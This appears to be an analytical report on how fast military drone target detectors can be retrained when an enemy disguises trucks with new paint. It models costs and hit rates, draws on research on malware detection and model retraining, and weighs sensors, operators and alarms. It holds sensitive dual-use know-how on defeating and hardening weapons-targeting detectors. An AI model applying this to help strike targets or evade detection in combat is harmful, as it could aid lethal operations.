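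Even the lower reading would be a large improvement on quarterly updates. Koslov credited most of it to better procedures rather than new technology. But the exercise started when the wing received a request, so the result leaves out the time it takes for an aircraft to encounter the signal and for someone to recognise it as new. DefenseScoop also notes that the three-hour target applied to prioritised threats. According to Breaking Defense, the gains were probably greatest for modern electronics, since some older systems need a lot of custom work.

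Updates for the F-35 have been slower. In 2017 DOT&E expected the F-35 laboratory to need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified set of mission data for a new version of the aircraft's software, which probably took longer than a routine update. Colonel Larry Fenner, who took over the wing in 2024, said that reprogramming had historically happened once or twice a year, and declined to describe the current cycle. According to a Navy press release that October, the squadron responsible had "cut days off our timeline" for Marine Corps F-35s and halved production time. If halving it saved only days, production previously took days or perhaps a few weeks, so most of the interval between updates must have been spent on other things.

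One of those is getting the data. F-35s record signals in flight, and reprogramming centres in the United States receive the recordings after the aircraft land. Engineers then look for anything new and decide whether it justifies an update. Fenner wanted software to do the first search, ideally during the flight, but hadn't yet seen a tool that was good enough.

Fenner said in Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) that the wing had also halved the time to reprogram jamming signals in some cases, but gave no starting figure. The wing tests how much a new signal disrupts its target, and runs further trials in simulation or on a range only if the effect is strong enough.

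Project AMMO and the Air Force both saved time by updating a file without waiting to update the whole machine. Updates to the F-35's main software were supposed to come every year but took 18 months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. If mission data could only be updated with each release, an enemy could change its radars several times between updates. Crews can likewise update a drone's detector on its own schedule if its designers let them replace the model without changing the flight controls or the fuze.

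### How long each stage takes

The times below come from different systems, and some cover more than one stage, so adding them up would not show how long any real detector takes to update. The first five rows cover producing a retrained model, and the next four cover getting it into service.

| Stage | Reported time | Source | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Unmeasured | None | Reviews of random video; trials with the side's own painted trucks |
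| Collecting examples | About a week for the sound of a new drone; probably longer for a disguised vehicle | CSIS | Staged recordings; edited images |
| Clearing secret pictures for developers | Delay described, length not given | Pierson | Training models where the pictures are kept |
| Labelling | An afternoon for ten people | Invented example, 5,000 frames | Common rules; a standing team of labellers |
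| Training | Minutes, for new sonar sounds | Lockheed Martin, in Peck | Small models; reserved computers |
| Regression testing | 13 to more than 45 months for F-35 software, from first test flight to release; not given separately for Project AMMO | DOT&E | Automatic tests on a permanent set of pictures |
| Security approval | About a year expected, for laboratory equipment rather than a model | DOT&E | Approving the update system once, in advance |
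| Converting the model for the drone | Not given separately for Project AMMO | None | Automatic conversion; test computers identical to the drone's |
| Delivery and installation | Six months before Project AMMO, under a week after; may include earlier stages | DIU, in gCaptain | Updates by radio; a model separate from other software |
| Several stages together, object detector | 20 to 32 hours per update, for new terrain | Government Executive and Breaking Defense, on Project Maven | Analysts who correct errors as they watch |
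| Several stages together, signal library | About three hours for many systems, in an exercise | Air & Space Forces Magazine | Rehearsed procedures; automatic search for new signals |

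## Comparing the two cycles in time and money

How often a detector works depends on both its update latency, $L$, and the enemy's reaction time, $R$. A one-week update is fast if the enemy repaints its trucks twice a year, but slow if it repaints them every few days. The small model below uses illustrative figures, though the latencies are close to those the US Navy reported before and after Project AMMO, and the reaction time is within the range reported from Ukraine.

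### A round of paint and retraining

Suppose that the evading side repaints its trucks only after the detector side has fielded a correction for the last pattern. Trucks with a new pattern appear on day 0, and the detector misses most of them until day $L$, when the corrected model reaches the drones. The evading side then takes $R$ days to notice that the pattern has stopped working and to field another. A round lasts $L + R$ days, and the detector is stale for the first $L$ of them:

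$$\text{stale share} = \frac{L}{L+R}$$

The hit rate is the share of trucks in view that the detector reports. If it is 0.90 with a current model and 0.25 with a stale one, the average over a round is

$$\bar h = \frac{0.25\,L + 0.90\,R}{L+R}$$

With $R$ at 30 days and $L$ at 180, the detector is stale 86% of the time and its average hit rate is 0.34. Cutting $L$ to 6 days reduces the stale share to 17% and raises the average to 0.79.

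The table adds money, assuming that each repaint costs the evading side $50,000 and each update costs the detector side $200,000.

| Update latency | Stale share | Average hit rate | Rounds per year | Updates per year | Repaints per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 86% | 0.34 | 1.7 | $0.35 million | $0.09 million |
| 90 days | 75% | 0.41 | 3.0 | $0.61 million | $0.15 million |
| 30 days | 50% | 0.58 | 6.1 | $1.22 million | $0.30 million |
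| 6 days | 17% | 0.79 | 10.1 | $2.03 million | $0.51 million |
| 1 day | 3% | 0.88 | 11.8 | $2.35 million | $0.59 million |

Cutting the first 90 days from the latency raises the hit rate by only 0.07, while cutting the 24 days between the third and fourth rows raises it by 0.22. An army that halves a six-month process and sees little improvement could easily conclude that speed doesn't matter, but the improvement is small because the process still takes three times as long as the enemy's.

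Faster model updates raise spending on both sides, because each update prompts the next repaint sooner. The detector side spends four times as much as the painters however fast it updates, so the difference in their spending grows from about $0.26 million a year to $1.5 million as the time gap between the two cycles shrinks.

Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends largely on how many trucks the drones see. Shortening the update cycle from 180 days to 6 adds $1.7 million a year to the cost of updates. If 5,000 trucks come into view in a year, the faster process finds about 2,240 more of them, at $750 for each additional truck. If only 200 come into view, it finds 90 more, at almost $19,000 each, or the price of three Hornets. Neither figure includes the cost of building the faster process.

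The evading side also gets less for its money when latency is shorter. A $50,000 repaint costs about $280 per day of cover at a latency of 180 days and about $8,300 at 6 days. If cover is worth less than that to the evading side, it will stop repainting, and the detector side will have a current model that needs no correction. The detector side therefore pays the $2 million only if the enemy keeps repainting.

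But faster updates also give the evading side more to gain from reacting faster. If it cuts $R$ from 30 days to 15, the average hit rate falls by 0.04 when updates take 180 days and by 0.08 when they take 6 days. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI in cybersecurity, describes a similar effect. The more a defender has invested, the more an attacker gains by degrading that investment, so the defender's early advantage can shrink as its spending grows.

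### Repainting without waiting

The evading side may not know when a correction arrives, and its units may repaint whenever they have time. Suppose changes come at random moments, $T$ days apart on average, and each correction still arrives $L$ days after the change. The detector is then stale whenever at least one change has occurred in the past $L$ days.

To find how often that happens, divide the $L$ days into $n$ short, equal pieces. The chance of a change in any one piece is about $L/(nT)$, so the chance of no change in all of them is

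$$\left(1-\frac{L}{nT}\right)^{n} \longrightarrow e^{-L/T}$$

as the pieces get shorter. The stale share is therefore $1-e^{-L/T}$.

At a latency of 180 days, an evading side that waits for each correction repaints every 210 days and keeps the detector stale 86% of the time. If it repaints just as often but at random, the share drops to 58%, because it sometimes replaces a pattern that still works. At a latency of 6 days, the shares are 17% and 15%. Good information about the detector therefore helps the evading side a lot when updates are slow, but very little when they are fast.

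If the trucks' pattern changed at random, every 30 days on average, a detector with a six-month latency would be stale more than 99% of the time. By the same formula, more than 99% of updates would arrive after the trucks already had another pattern. Responding to every change would cost the detector side $2.4 million a year, more than the table's figure for 6 days. The formula assumes that engineers can work on several corrections at once. If they have to finish one before starting the next, they fall further behind or have to skip patterns.

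### Loosening the assumptions

*Reaction time.* The reported adaptation times in Ukraine mostly fall between two weeks and three months. Over that range, a six-day latency gives an average hit rate of about 0.7 to 0.86, and a 180-day latency gives 0.30 to 0.47. Fast updates therefore give a higher hit rate despite the uncertainty about $R$.

In the model, the evading side never runs out of patterns that are new to the detector. If it has only five, and the detector keeps recognising each one after the correction, the detector is stale for $5L$ days in total, which is 30 days at the faster speed and two and a half years at the slower one. But if engineers drop the old pictures from the training set, an old pattern may work again.

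The detector may also get better at handling patterns it has never seen. If its stale hit rate rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the average hit rate at a 180-day latency rises from 0.34 to 0.56. To match that through speed alone, the detector side would have to cut its latency to about a month.

*Partial success.* If only 40% of trucks carry the new pattern, the detector still finds 64% of all trucks while it is stale, and the 180-day average is 0.68. A correction can also be partial, as when Stein and colleagues retrained their detector on edited pictures. If the hit rate after a correction only reaches 0.55, cutting the latency from 180 days to 6 raises the average from 0.29 to 0.50, less than half the gain in the original example.

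Three groups of trucks might each use their own patterns and change them independently. With a six-day latency, correcting each change separately takes about 30 updates a year and costs $6.1 million. A monthly release that combines all the finished corrections costs $2.4 million, but each correction waits another 15 days on average. This raises the stale share from 17% to 41% and lowers the average hit rate from 0.79 to 0.63. Combining corrections therefore saves $3.7 million a year but gives up about a third of what the detector side gained by cutting the latency from 180 days to six.

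Correcting a detector for one kind of countermeasure may do little against others. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trained a detector against one type of automated influence agent, then let new agents learn to evade it. The detector missed 31% of the agents of the type it had trained against, but 41% and 64% of those of two other types. The study's best detector missed 18% to 23% of each type.

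The detector side can make it harder for the enemy to judge whether a paint pattern works. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) analysed a game in which an attacker weighs the reward from an attack against the penalty for being detected, and a defender weighs detections against false alarms. They found that the defender should choose at random among a few simple rules with different thresholds. If half of a brigade's drones reported anything above 0.4 and the other half anything above 0.6, only half of them would report a truck that scored 0.5. The painters would need more losses to tell whether the paint worked, though the drones with the lower threshold would raise more false alarms.

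### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) is a well-known game from computer security in which two players compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment for a fixed cost, but finds out who held the resource only by making a move. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of its moves. In the case of detectors, the evading side takes control with a new paint pattern, and the detector's operator regains it by fielding a correction.

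In the simplest version, both sides move at regular intervals, each starting at a random point. The evading side repaints every $d_e$ days, and the detector side updates less often, every $d_d$ days. The chance that a given interval between repaints contains an update is $d_e/d_d$. When it does, the update falls halfway through on average, so the detector side has control for an average of half that interval. Its overall share of control is therefore $d_e/(2d_d)$.

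Van Dijk and colleagues calculated the pair of schedules at which neither player would gain by moving faster or slower. On these schedules, the player with cheaper moves moves more often, by the same ratio as the costs. The other player's score is zero, because it spends as much on moves as its time in control is worth. If an update costs four times as much as a repaint, the detector side has control one eighth of the time.

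To express the schedules in days, assume that control is worth $10,000 a day to either side (another invented figure). The evading side then repaints every 40 days and the detector side updates every 160, for an average hit rate of 0.33. Long intervals between updates can therefore be a sensible response to expensive updates, though they can also result from bureaucracy. If an update cost $25,000 instead of $200,000, the detector side would update every 10 days, the evading side would repaint every 20, and the detector side would have control three-quarters of the time.

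A player that moves fast enough can make the other give up. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues turn this and other results into advice for people who run computer systems. In the truck example, updates less than five days apart would make the attacker give up, since a $50,000 repaint would then buy less than five days of control worth $10,000 a day. But at $200,000 each, those updates would cost more than $40,000 a day. The strategy makes sense only if an update costs less than a repaint.

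Bowers and colleagues also warn against predictable schedules. An opponent that learns when the last move took place can move immediately after the next one and stay in control almost all the time. If every drone gets its new model on the first of the month, the evading side can repaint on the second. Irregular update dates would help, as would keeping secret which patterns a new model recognises.

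In FlipIt, a move works immediately, whatever the opponent has done. An army can't regain control just by updating early, because an update only helps against patterns its engineers have pictures of. The game also leaves out the months between deciding on an update and fielding it.

*When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) comes somewhat closer to the detector problem. In its model, an attack takes a random time to succeed, much as a repaint takes $R$ days. The defender learns what happened only at its next move, and only if the attack has already succeeded. It also doesn't know in advance how long attacks usually take, so it must find the best interval between updates by trial.

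The method of Zheng and colleagues starts with the longest candidate interval, because the defender can learn from a long wait what would have happened with every shorter one. It then drops the intervals that appear too costly. This suits a large online service that can pool thousands of similar attacks, and they mention about 600,000 compromised logins a day at Facebook. An army gets perhaps ten rounds a year to learn from, and each trial of a long interval leaves its drones flying with a stale model. The defender in Zheng and colleagues' model also regains control as soon as it moves, so their model has an $R$ but no $L$.

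### When retraining pays

Machine learning researchers ask a related question about models that become outdated without an enemy. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the cost of a model's errors to the cost of retraining and look for the schedule with the lowest total. They also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over $n$ periods:

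$$r \le n - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\delta}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and $\delta$ is the most that one more period of data can change the error rate.

Suppose the period is 12 months, each update costs $200,000, and there are 400 trucks a month that cost $1,000 each if missed. Then $\alpha$ is 0.5. If new data can improve the detector by at most 0.4 percentage points a month, the limit is below one and retraining never pays. If a new paint pattern can change the error rate by 65 points, the limit is 11, which rules out almost nothing. The formula is useful for deciding to ignore slow changes, but it is little help in deciding when to respond to a countermeasure.

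Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible new ones, then retrains if that looks cheaper even on a pessimistic forecast. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and an older method did slightly better on the seventh, a flight delay dataset. On electricity price data, it retrained 2.5 times on average when retraining was cheap and reached 75% accuracy. When retraining was expensive, it retrained 0.1 times on average and reached 68%. A schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future would have retrained 5.6 times in the cheap case and reached 83%.

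The forecasts rely on past changes in accuracy being some guide to future ones. That may hold when the changes come from mud, seasons and gradual wear on vehicles, but it is much less likely to hold when an enemy can choose its next pattern because the detector has never seen it.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) includes the delay between deciding to retrain a model and deploying the new one, which most of this research leaves out. Dasari simulated 3,933 data streams, each with a limited number of retrainings. During each delay, the old model stayed in use and no other retraining could start. The study compared a fixed schedule with two kinds of alarm, one that responded to a high error rate and another that used a statistical test for a change in errors.

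The most relevant runs used models that did not change between retrainings, as a drone's does not. After one sudden change in artificial data, retraining on a fixed schedule gave 70% accuracy, compared with 62% when the error alarm triggered retraining, 61% when the statistical test did, and 49% without retraining. The error alarm often reacted to noise, and with the shortest of the three main delays it used up all its retrainings before the change. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule only when the data kept switching between two states, and that difference could have been chance.

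Cutting the delay from 520 steps to 11 improved the fixed schedule's accuracy by less than one percentage point after a single change. When the data switched every 1,000 steps, the same cut improved accuracy by almost five points. This fits the $L$ and $R$ model, in which latency matters in proportion to how soon the next change comes.

Delay can also reduce the number of planned updates that take place. Dasari's schedule allowed 20 retrainings, one every 500 steps, but with a delay of 520 steps, each was still under way when the next was due, so every other retraining was skipped, leaving about ten. An army that plans monthly updates but needs six weeks for each would likewise get one every two months, unless it can work on two at once.

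When Dasari's models adjusted slightly after every labelled example, no retraining policy did noticeably better than never retraining. The study used only a simple linear model, and the result assumes that correct labels arrive immediately. A drone crew can't label a truck that nobody noticed, so the alarms would probably do even worse in a war than in the simulation.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, had more success with alarms. In 400 experiments with malicious software, retraining only when an alarm detected a change was nearly as accurate as retraining at regular intervals, and required fewer new models. Their alarms detected changes in the incoming data instead of counting errors, so they needed no labels. A military version might detect an increase in vehicle-sized objects unlike anything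 in the training set. It could give an early warning of striped vehicles, but someone would still have to check whether the detector was missing them.

### What malware detection shows

Malware is probably the best-studied case of people changing things to evade a trained detector. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, updated a detector once a month with 500 newly labelled files, then tested it on the following month's malware. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in each test month had not appeared the month before. The basic detector took 0.24 hours to train and found 70.3% of ordinary malware.

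Li and colleagues then trained versions to resist deliberate evasion. The slowest to train took 18.4 hours per update and reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 13% to 3%, but found only 31.3% of ordinary malware. A faster one took 0.76 hours, reduced the success rate to 5% and still found 70.0%. Neither helped against another type of attack, which succeeded every time.

Eighteen hours of training would add little to a six-day latency, so the lost detections are the bigger concern. If a correction reduced a truck detector's current hit rate in the same proportion, from 0.90 to 0.40, its average hit rate at a six-day latency would be 0.38. The detector side would have paid for ten updates a year and done only slightly better than with ordinary updates every six months.

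In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) let adaptive malware and a defence respond to each other on isolated virtual machines over four generations. Luo's detector caught the original malware 93% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3.84%. In the fourth generation, one variant survived all three of its runs undetected. When the defence relied on a blacklist that never caught anything, the malware was under no pressure to change. By the same logic, Russia has little reason to repaint its trucks until it starts losing some because of a detector.

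Luo argues that frequent releases favour the defender even if each one improves detection only slightly. The defender can train on stored data as often as it likes, while the attacker learns from live attempts made one at a time, each of which risks discovery. Luo estimates that this gives the defender 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data. Frequent releases also slow the attacker's learning, because each new detector makes some of the attacker's earlier results obsolete. Luo gives no figure for the effect of release frequency, so this is more a plausible argument than a measured result.

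The argument applies fairly well to the painted trucks. By the earlier estimate, an army needs about a week of losses to recognise a pattern that prevents nine in ten losses, but three months to recognise one that prevents three in ten. If the detector changes every week, only the most effective patterns have time to show up in the losses. If that lengthened the painters' reaction time from 30 days to 60, the average hit rate at a six-day latency would rise from 0.79 to 0.84.

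An update sets the enemy back only if it changes what the enemy has learned. *Moving Target Defense for Service-oriented Mission-critical Networks* (2023) uses a game that distinguishes a move that only recaptures a system from one that also alters it, so that the attacker loses its earlier knowledge. Adding striped trucks to the training set is mostly like recapturing, because whatever the enemy knows about netting is still true. Adding a thermal camera would come closer to altering the system. Updates also don't set back units that repaint without checking their losses.

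### From files to trucks

Malware researchers have far more examples than developers of military detectors. Li and colleagues had between 1,210 and 1,618 malware samples for each month from July to December 2024. The open-source count of burned Russian trucks reached just over 60 in three weeks, and only some of those would have carried any particular pattern. Researchers can also keep studying a malware file after it is found, while a drone may capture only a few seconds of blurred video of a passing truck. Military detector developers therefore have much less of the data advantage that Luo describes.

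Labelling can be slow in both fields. *SEED* (2026), a study of malware detection with a limited labelling budget, cites evidence that labels from multi-scanner services can take weeks to several months to settle. It tests delays of one, three and eleven months before using such samples for repeated training. A person can usually label a striped truck at a glance, so once the picture exists, labelling should be faster for vehicles than for software.

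Repainting a truck costs much more than changing a file. The $50,000 repaint in the model covers paint and labour for a whole fleet, and some trucks will still have the old pattern weeks later, whereas software can spread at almost no cost per copy. This difference favours the detector side, but that side also faces physical delays that a security company with permanently connected customers largely avoids.

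Human operators reduce the value of faster updates because they find some of the trucks that the detector misses. If they find 40% of those trucks (an invented share), the combined hit rate is 0.94 with a current model and 0.55 with a stale one. Cutting the latency from 180 days to 6 then raises the average hit rate from 0.61 to 0.88, a gain of 0.27, compared with 0.45 for drones that search without an operator.

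## Ways to depend less on retraining

An operator who spots trucks that the detector misses is useful from the first day of a new paint pattern, before anyone has a picture to train on. Several other methods raise a stale detector's hit rate. Some shorten the update latency, $L$, and a few lengthen the enemy's reaction time, $R$, by making the next countermeasure harder to find or more expensive to build.

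### A second sensor

Paint doesn't hide engine heat, so a thermal camera may still pick out a striped truck, especially, as Newdick notes, at longer infrared wavelengths.

The share of trucks the software finds depends on how it combines the two cameras' results. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary camera's detector finds 90% of plain trucks, a thermal camera's finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated. If the software reports a truck whenever either detector flags one, it finds $1 - 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 97%. If both have to agree, it finds 63%. If stripes cut the ordinary camera's share to 25%, the software still finds 78% of the trucks under the first rule, but only 18% under the second, which is fewer than the ordinary camera finds by itself.

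The looser rule produces more false alarms. A civilian KamAZ is about as warm as a military one, so thermal images do little to distinguish them. If the ordinary detector wrongly flags 0.5% of civilian vehicles and the thermal one 5%, then on a road with 980 civilian vehicles a day, the looser rule produces about 54 false alarms a day and the stricter rule about one every four days.

A vote among three sensors is a compromise. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mounted three cameras on a drone. The first is thermal. The second splits red and near-infrared light into 25 bands, which helps distinguish paint and netting from real vegetation. The third measures polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate), which often brings out the edges of man-made surfaces. Each camera had its own small detector.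 The software accepted a target if at least two detectors placed overlapping boxes on it, or if one scored it above 0.75.

The vote reached an mAP of 82.7 on camouflaged vehicles, against 73.1 to 77.2 for the single cameras. It found 70% of the targets, compared with 62% for the best single camera and 52% for the thermal one. The targets were scale models, typically the equivalent of 26 to 39 pixels square. The thermal camera missed a metal tank, because metal tends to emit little infrared and to reflect its surroundings' infrared. Infrared might do better on a real truck with a running engine. But Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same five types of model, so their result doesn't show how well the vote would work against a disguise that appears after training.

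Combining sensors also creates new ways to fail. Three lenses give slightly different views, so the boxes around a small target may not overlap. When the researchers removed a step that enlarges small boxes to compensate, mAP fell to 26.0. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used edited images to test an attack designed against both visible and infrared sensors. The attack cut one visible-infrared detector's mAP from 88 to 22, while older attacks on appearance alone did much less damage.

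Thermal covers and heated decoys are more practical for an army. In June 2026, Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones can tell real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat, but the ministry gave no success rate. Nine months earlier, the Snake Island Institute had judged that fully automating such checks was not yet possible. A heater can warm a plywood decoy, but reproducing how heat spreads from an engine to an exhaust takes more work.

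A thermal cover also helps much less without the paint. If the cover lowers the share of trucks that the thermal detector finds from 70% to 20%, the looser rule still finds 92% of covered trucks in plain green, but only 40% of those that are both covered and striped. The evading side therefore has to buy and maintain both countermeasures, which should lengthen $R$.

The side using the detector has to buy a second sensor for every drone. The Hornet is a polystyrene aircraft that carries 4.5 kilograms, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), so a heavier camera may mean a smaller warhead. Rozouvan reported in September 2026, in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. If a thermal camera added $500 to each (an invented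 price), it would cost $5 million a quarter, enough for 25 model updates at the $200,000 assumed earlier. Putting the camera on a reusable scout would be much cheaper. Azov already pairs drones in some attacks, one watching the target while another hits it, according to Altman.

Engineers can use public data to learn what a warm truck looks like. *FoCal* (2026), a study of combined visible and infrared detection, describes a set of 28,439 paired drone images of cars, buses, trucks, vans and freight cars. Engineers would still have to film trucks under thermal covers themselves.

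### Watching the video or approving alerts

A spokesperson for Ukraine's Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes, and the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* says an operator makes the final decision on each target. But human approval alone doesn't counter painted stripes, because an operator who sees only what the software flags can't choose a striped truck that the software misses.

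*C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a drone system the US Army has been developing. The drone takes off, searches an area and sends back detected targets without further human input, and soldiers then choose which ones to nominate for attack. The Army wants to spare soldiers the fatigue of watching video for long periods, but if they stop watching the full video, they will no longer catch targets the detector misses. A squad leader who tested the system called it "a game changer". It was not yet in service in August 2025.

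Approval can help indirectly by making a lower threshold tolerable. The striped truck in the earlier invented example scored 0.43, so a threshold of 0.4 would flag it. Suppose this threshold causes 60 false alerts an hour per drone, and an operator needs three seconds to dismiss each one. An operator overseeing four drones would spend 12 minutes of every hour on them. If a threshold of 0.3 caused ten times as many false alerts, the operator would have two hours of work for every hour of flying.

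An operator watching the full video should catch an obvious disguise. More than 10,000 Hornets in three months is about 110 a day. If each searches for an hour (another invented figure) and has its own operator, 14 people on eight-hour shifts could cover them all. An army can find that many people, but keeping them alert is harder, and launches probably come in bursts that would need more operators at once. The Hornet can strike at 200 kilometres an hour, fast enough to cover 500 metres of road in nine seconds. An operator dividing attention among four feeds could easily miss a truck in that time.

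The Radionavigation Laboratory expects AI to take on more of the work as drones multiply, which would leave fewer people looking at each feed.

The operator also needs a working link, at least until the drone has its target. Azov uses Starlink and other links that its officer would not name. In *Российские военные нашли способ противодействия американским "Хорнетам"* (Тюлюбаева, 2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti, a Russian artillery commander said in June that Hornets were hard to fight but could be jammed if crews switched the jammer on early enough. The commander gave no figures. The Azov officer told Altman that electronic warfare made up only about a tenth of the effort to stop drones, and that other methods included nets, shotguns and interceptors.

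Once the operator has chosen a target, the drone can lock on and continue without its link to the operator, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. CSIS credits autonomous navigation with raising the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A design in which a person chooses the target and the drone steers itself should therefore keep much of that gain.

Russia's V2U drone seems to have no operator to fall back on. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no components for operator control in intercepted V2Us, which appear to select their own targets. If so, no operator can correct the detector when it misses a truck painted with stripes. Painting stripes on trucks might therefore help Ukraine more against the V2U than it helps Russia against the Hornet.

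Operators can also shorten $L$. When an operator selects a truck that the detector didn't box, the software can save the image as a miss. Engineers then learn of the failure within a day or so and start collecting examples immediately.

### Training on paint that nobody has used yet

Engineers don't have to wait for a new pattern before training on it. They can take pictures of ordinary trucks, or a three-dimensional model of one, and have a program apply thousands of random paint schemes. Training then looks for weights that keep this average small:

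$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(T_j(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $T_j$ is one of $m$ random repaintings, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The label remains "truck" whatever the paint, so colour no longer helps lower the loss. In the invented example, green sides supplied 1.4 of the plain truck's 3.4 points. Training on random paint would shift most of that weight to the wheels and outline, so stripes would lower the truck's score much less.

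In the closest measurement, Stein and colleagues recovered about 13 of 30 lost mAP points with artificial camouflage. If the same proportion held for striped trucks, the stale hit rate in the earlier model would rise from 0.25 to about 0.54. With a six-month latency, the average hit rate would rise from 0.34 to 0.59. The conversion is rough because mAP isn't a hit rate, but it shows why advance training is worth trying. Making 100,000 pictures at one a second takes little more than a day.

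Newdick wonders how hard it would be to overcome "infinite" dazzle patterns. A detector that has learned to rely little on paint doesn't need to have seen every pattern. Engineers can check for this by leaving one kind of pattern out of training and then testing the detector on it. If a detector trained on stripes and blotches also finds trucks painted with leaf-like swirls, it will probably handle other new patterns too.

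A detector trained on random paint patterns may still fail on a truck with boards over its wheels, because that training doesn't cover changes of shape. To exploit this weakness, the evading side has to switch from paint to nets, frames or boards, which take longer to fit and may get in the way of loading. Advance training should therefore lengthen $R$ as well as raise the stale hit rate. The drawback, as discussed earlier, is broader recognition, which brings more false alarms on civilian lorries.

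For thermal cameras, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) translates ordinary images into infrared ones. That could give engineers more infrared images of uncovered vehicles, but not of trucks under thermal covers.

### Alarms for unfamiliar objects

A striped truck that scores 0.43 is not shown on the operator's screen, even though the software has found a truck-sized object on a road. An alarm for unfamiliar objects would report it as an unknown vehicle.

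The software first has to find the object without deciding what it is. It could look for anything of vehicle size that moves along a road, after allowing for the drone's own motion. It then compares the object's features, $\phi(x)$, with those of the vehicles in the training set:

$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert$$

If the distance $d(x)$ from an input $x$ to the nearest vehicle in the training data exceeds a limit, the software raises an alarm. The detector's confidence score is a poor substitute for this distance. The US Air Force found that its program reported high confidence even though it was mostly wrong.

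Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten of the 1,000 vehicles on the earlier road are now striped trucks. If the alarm catches eight of them and goes off for 1% of the other vehicles, the crew gets about 18 alerts a day, which people can check in a few minutes. More importantly, they learn about the stripes on the first day, and the software has already saved the pictures that engineers need for retraining. The malware experiments by Berruz Chungata and colleagues are encouraging because their alarms worked without labels, but they did not involve finding a small object in moving video.

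Unfamiliar vehicles aren't necessarily military, since a combine harvester or a fairground lorry may also be unlike anything in the training set. Newdick suggests treating the stripes themselves as a sign of a hostile vehicle, which might work until someone paints a civilian truck the same way. Without an operator to check, a drone should only report the vehicle, so the alarm shortens $L$ but doesn't stop the vehicle.

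The evading side can defeat the alarm by making its trucks look ordinary. A plain grey tarpaulin may make a truck look enough like the civilian vehicles in the training set to keep $d(x)$ small. The evading side can also swamp the crew with alerts by painting stripes on wrecks. At the $60 of paint per truck assumed earlier, striping 100 wrecks would cost as much as one Hornet.

### Detectors steered by words or a few pictures

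An ordinary detector has a fixed list of classes, each with its own weights. Developers can instead train a model on a very large collection of captioned pictures, so that it learns to turn both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared. The software then scores each box by how closely its numbers match those of the phrase:

$$s(x,t) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\psi(t)\rVert}$$

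Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector for the picture in the box and $\psi(t)$ is the vector for the phrase $t$. An operator who hears about the stripes can type "truck painted in black and white stripes" without changing the model's weights. If the new look is hard to describe, the operator can supply five or ten pictures, and the software uses the average of their vectors in place of $\psi(t)$.

Either version could remove most of the collection, labelling and training time from $L$. Delivery would also be much faster, because a list of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, while the small detector described earlier takes up ten megabytes. Over the assumed underwater link of one kilobit a second, the list would take 16 seconds to send and the detector 22 hours.

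The closest evidence for the striped trucks is the Russian bloggers' informal chatbot test, which is a poor guide to what a drone's small computer could do. Collections of captioned images also contain few thermal or sonar images, so a phrase may do little to help a model recognize an object with those sensors, and example pictures would be the better choice.

A new phrase can cause new mistakes. "Black and white stripes" may also match a road barrier or a pedestrian crossing, and few captions distinguish a T-72 from a T-90. Someone still has to run a regression test before crews rely on the phrase. People also have to notice the disguise before they can describe it, so this method works best alongside an alarm or an attentive operator. The evading side can respond with a look that no useful phrase separates from civilian traffic, such as a lorry with a grey tarpaulin.

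### Corrections made by the units themselves

Units can also correct models without waiting for a central team. Defence Blog's *U.S. military adopts Raft system for battlefield computer vision tasks* reports that US Central Command chose the Raft AI Mission System for this after a five-day competitive evaluation. Users can build and change detection models in the system without programming. The company, Raft, says that operators who were trained during the evaluation made new models for unplanned missions without outside help, and that the system lets them update models in days instead of weeks or months.

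The contract is good evidence that Central Command preferred Raft's tool to its competitors'. Raft claimed the time saving without giving accuracy figures or describing the updates it had timed. Dstl's claim that British soldiers can adapt their models within 24 hours has similar gaps. Raft's examples included satellite images, maritime monitoring and drone threats, but getting a new model onto thousands of attack drones stored in boxes is a separate problem.

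Ukrainian units can change hardware quickly. Azov tested its longer-range drones in early winter and used them in combat about a month later. An Azov officer told Altman that every unit should have its own drone laboratory. Azov's changes involved engines and communications, where a failed test is usually obvious. But a unit that retrains a detector may not notice that the detector has become worse at finding howitzers.

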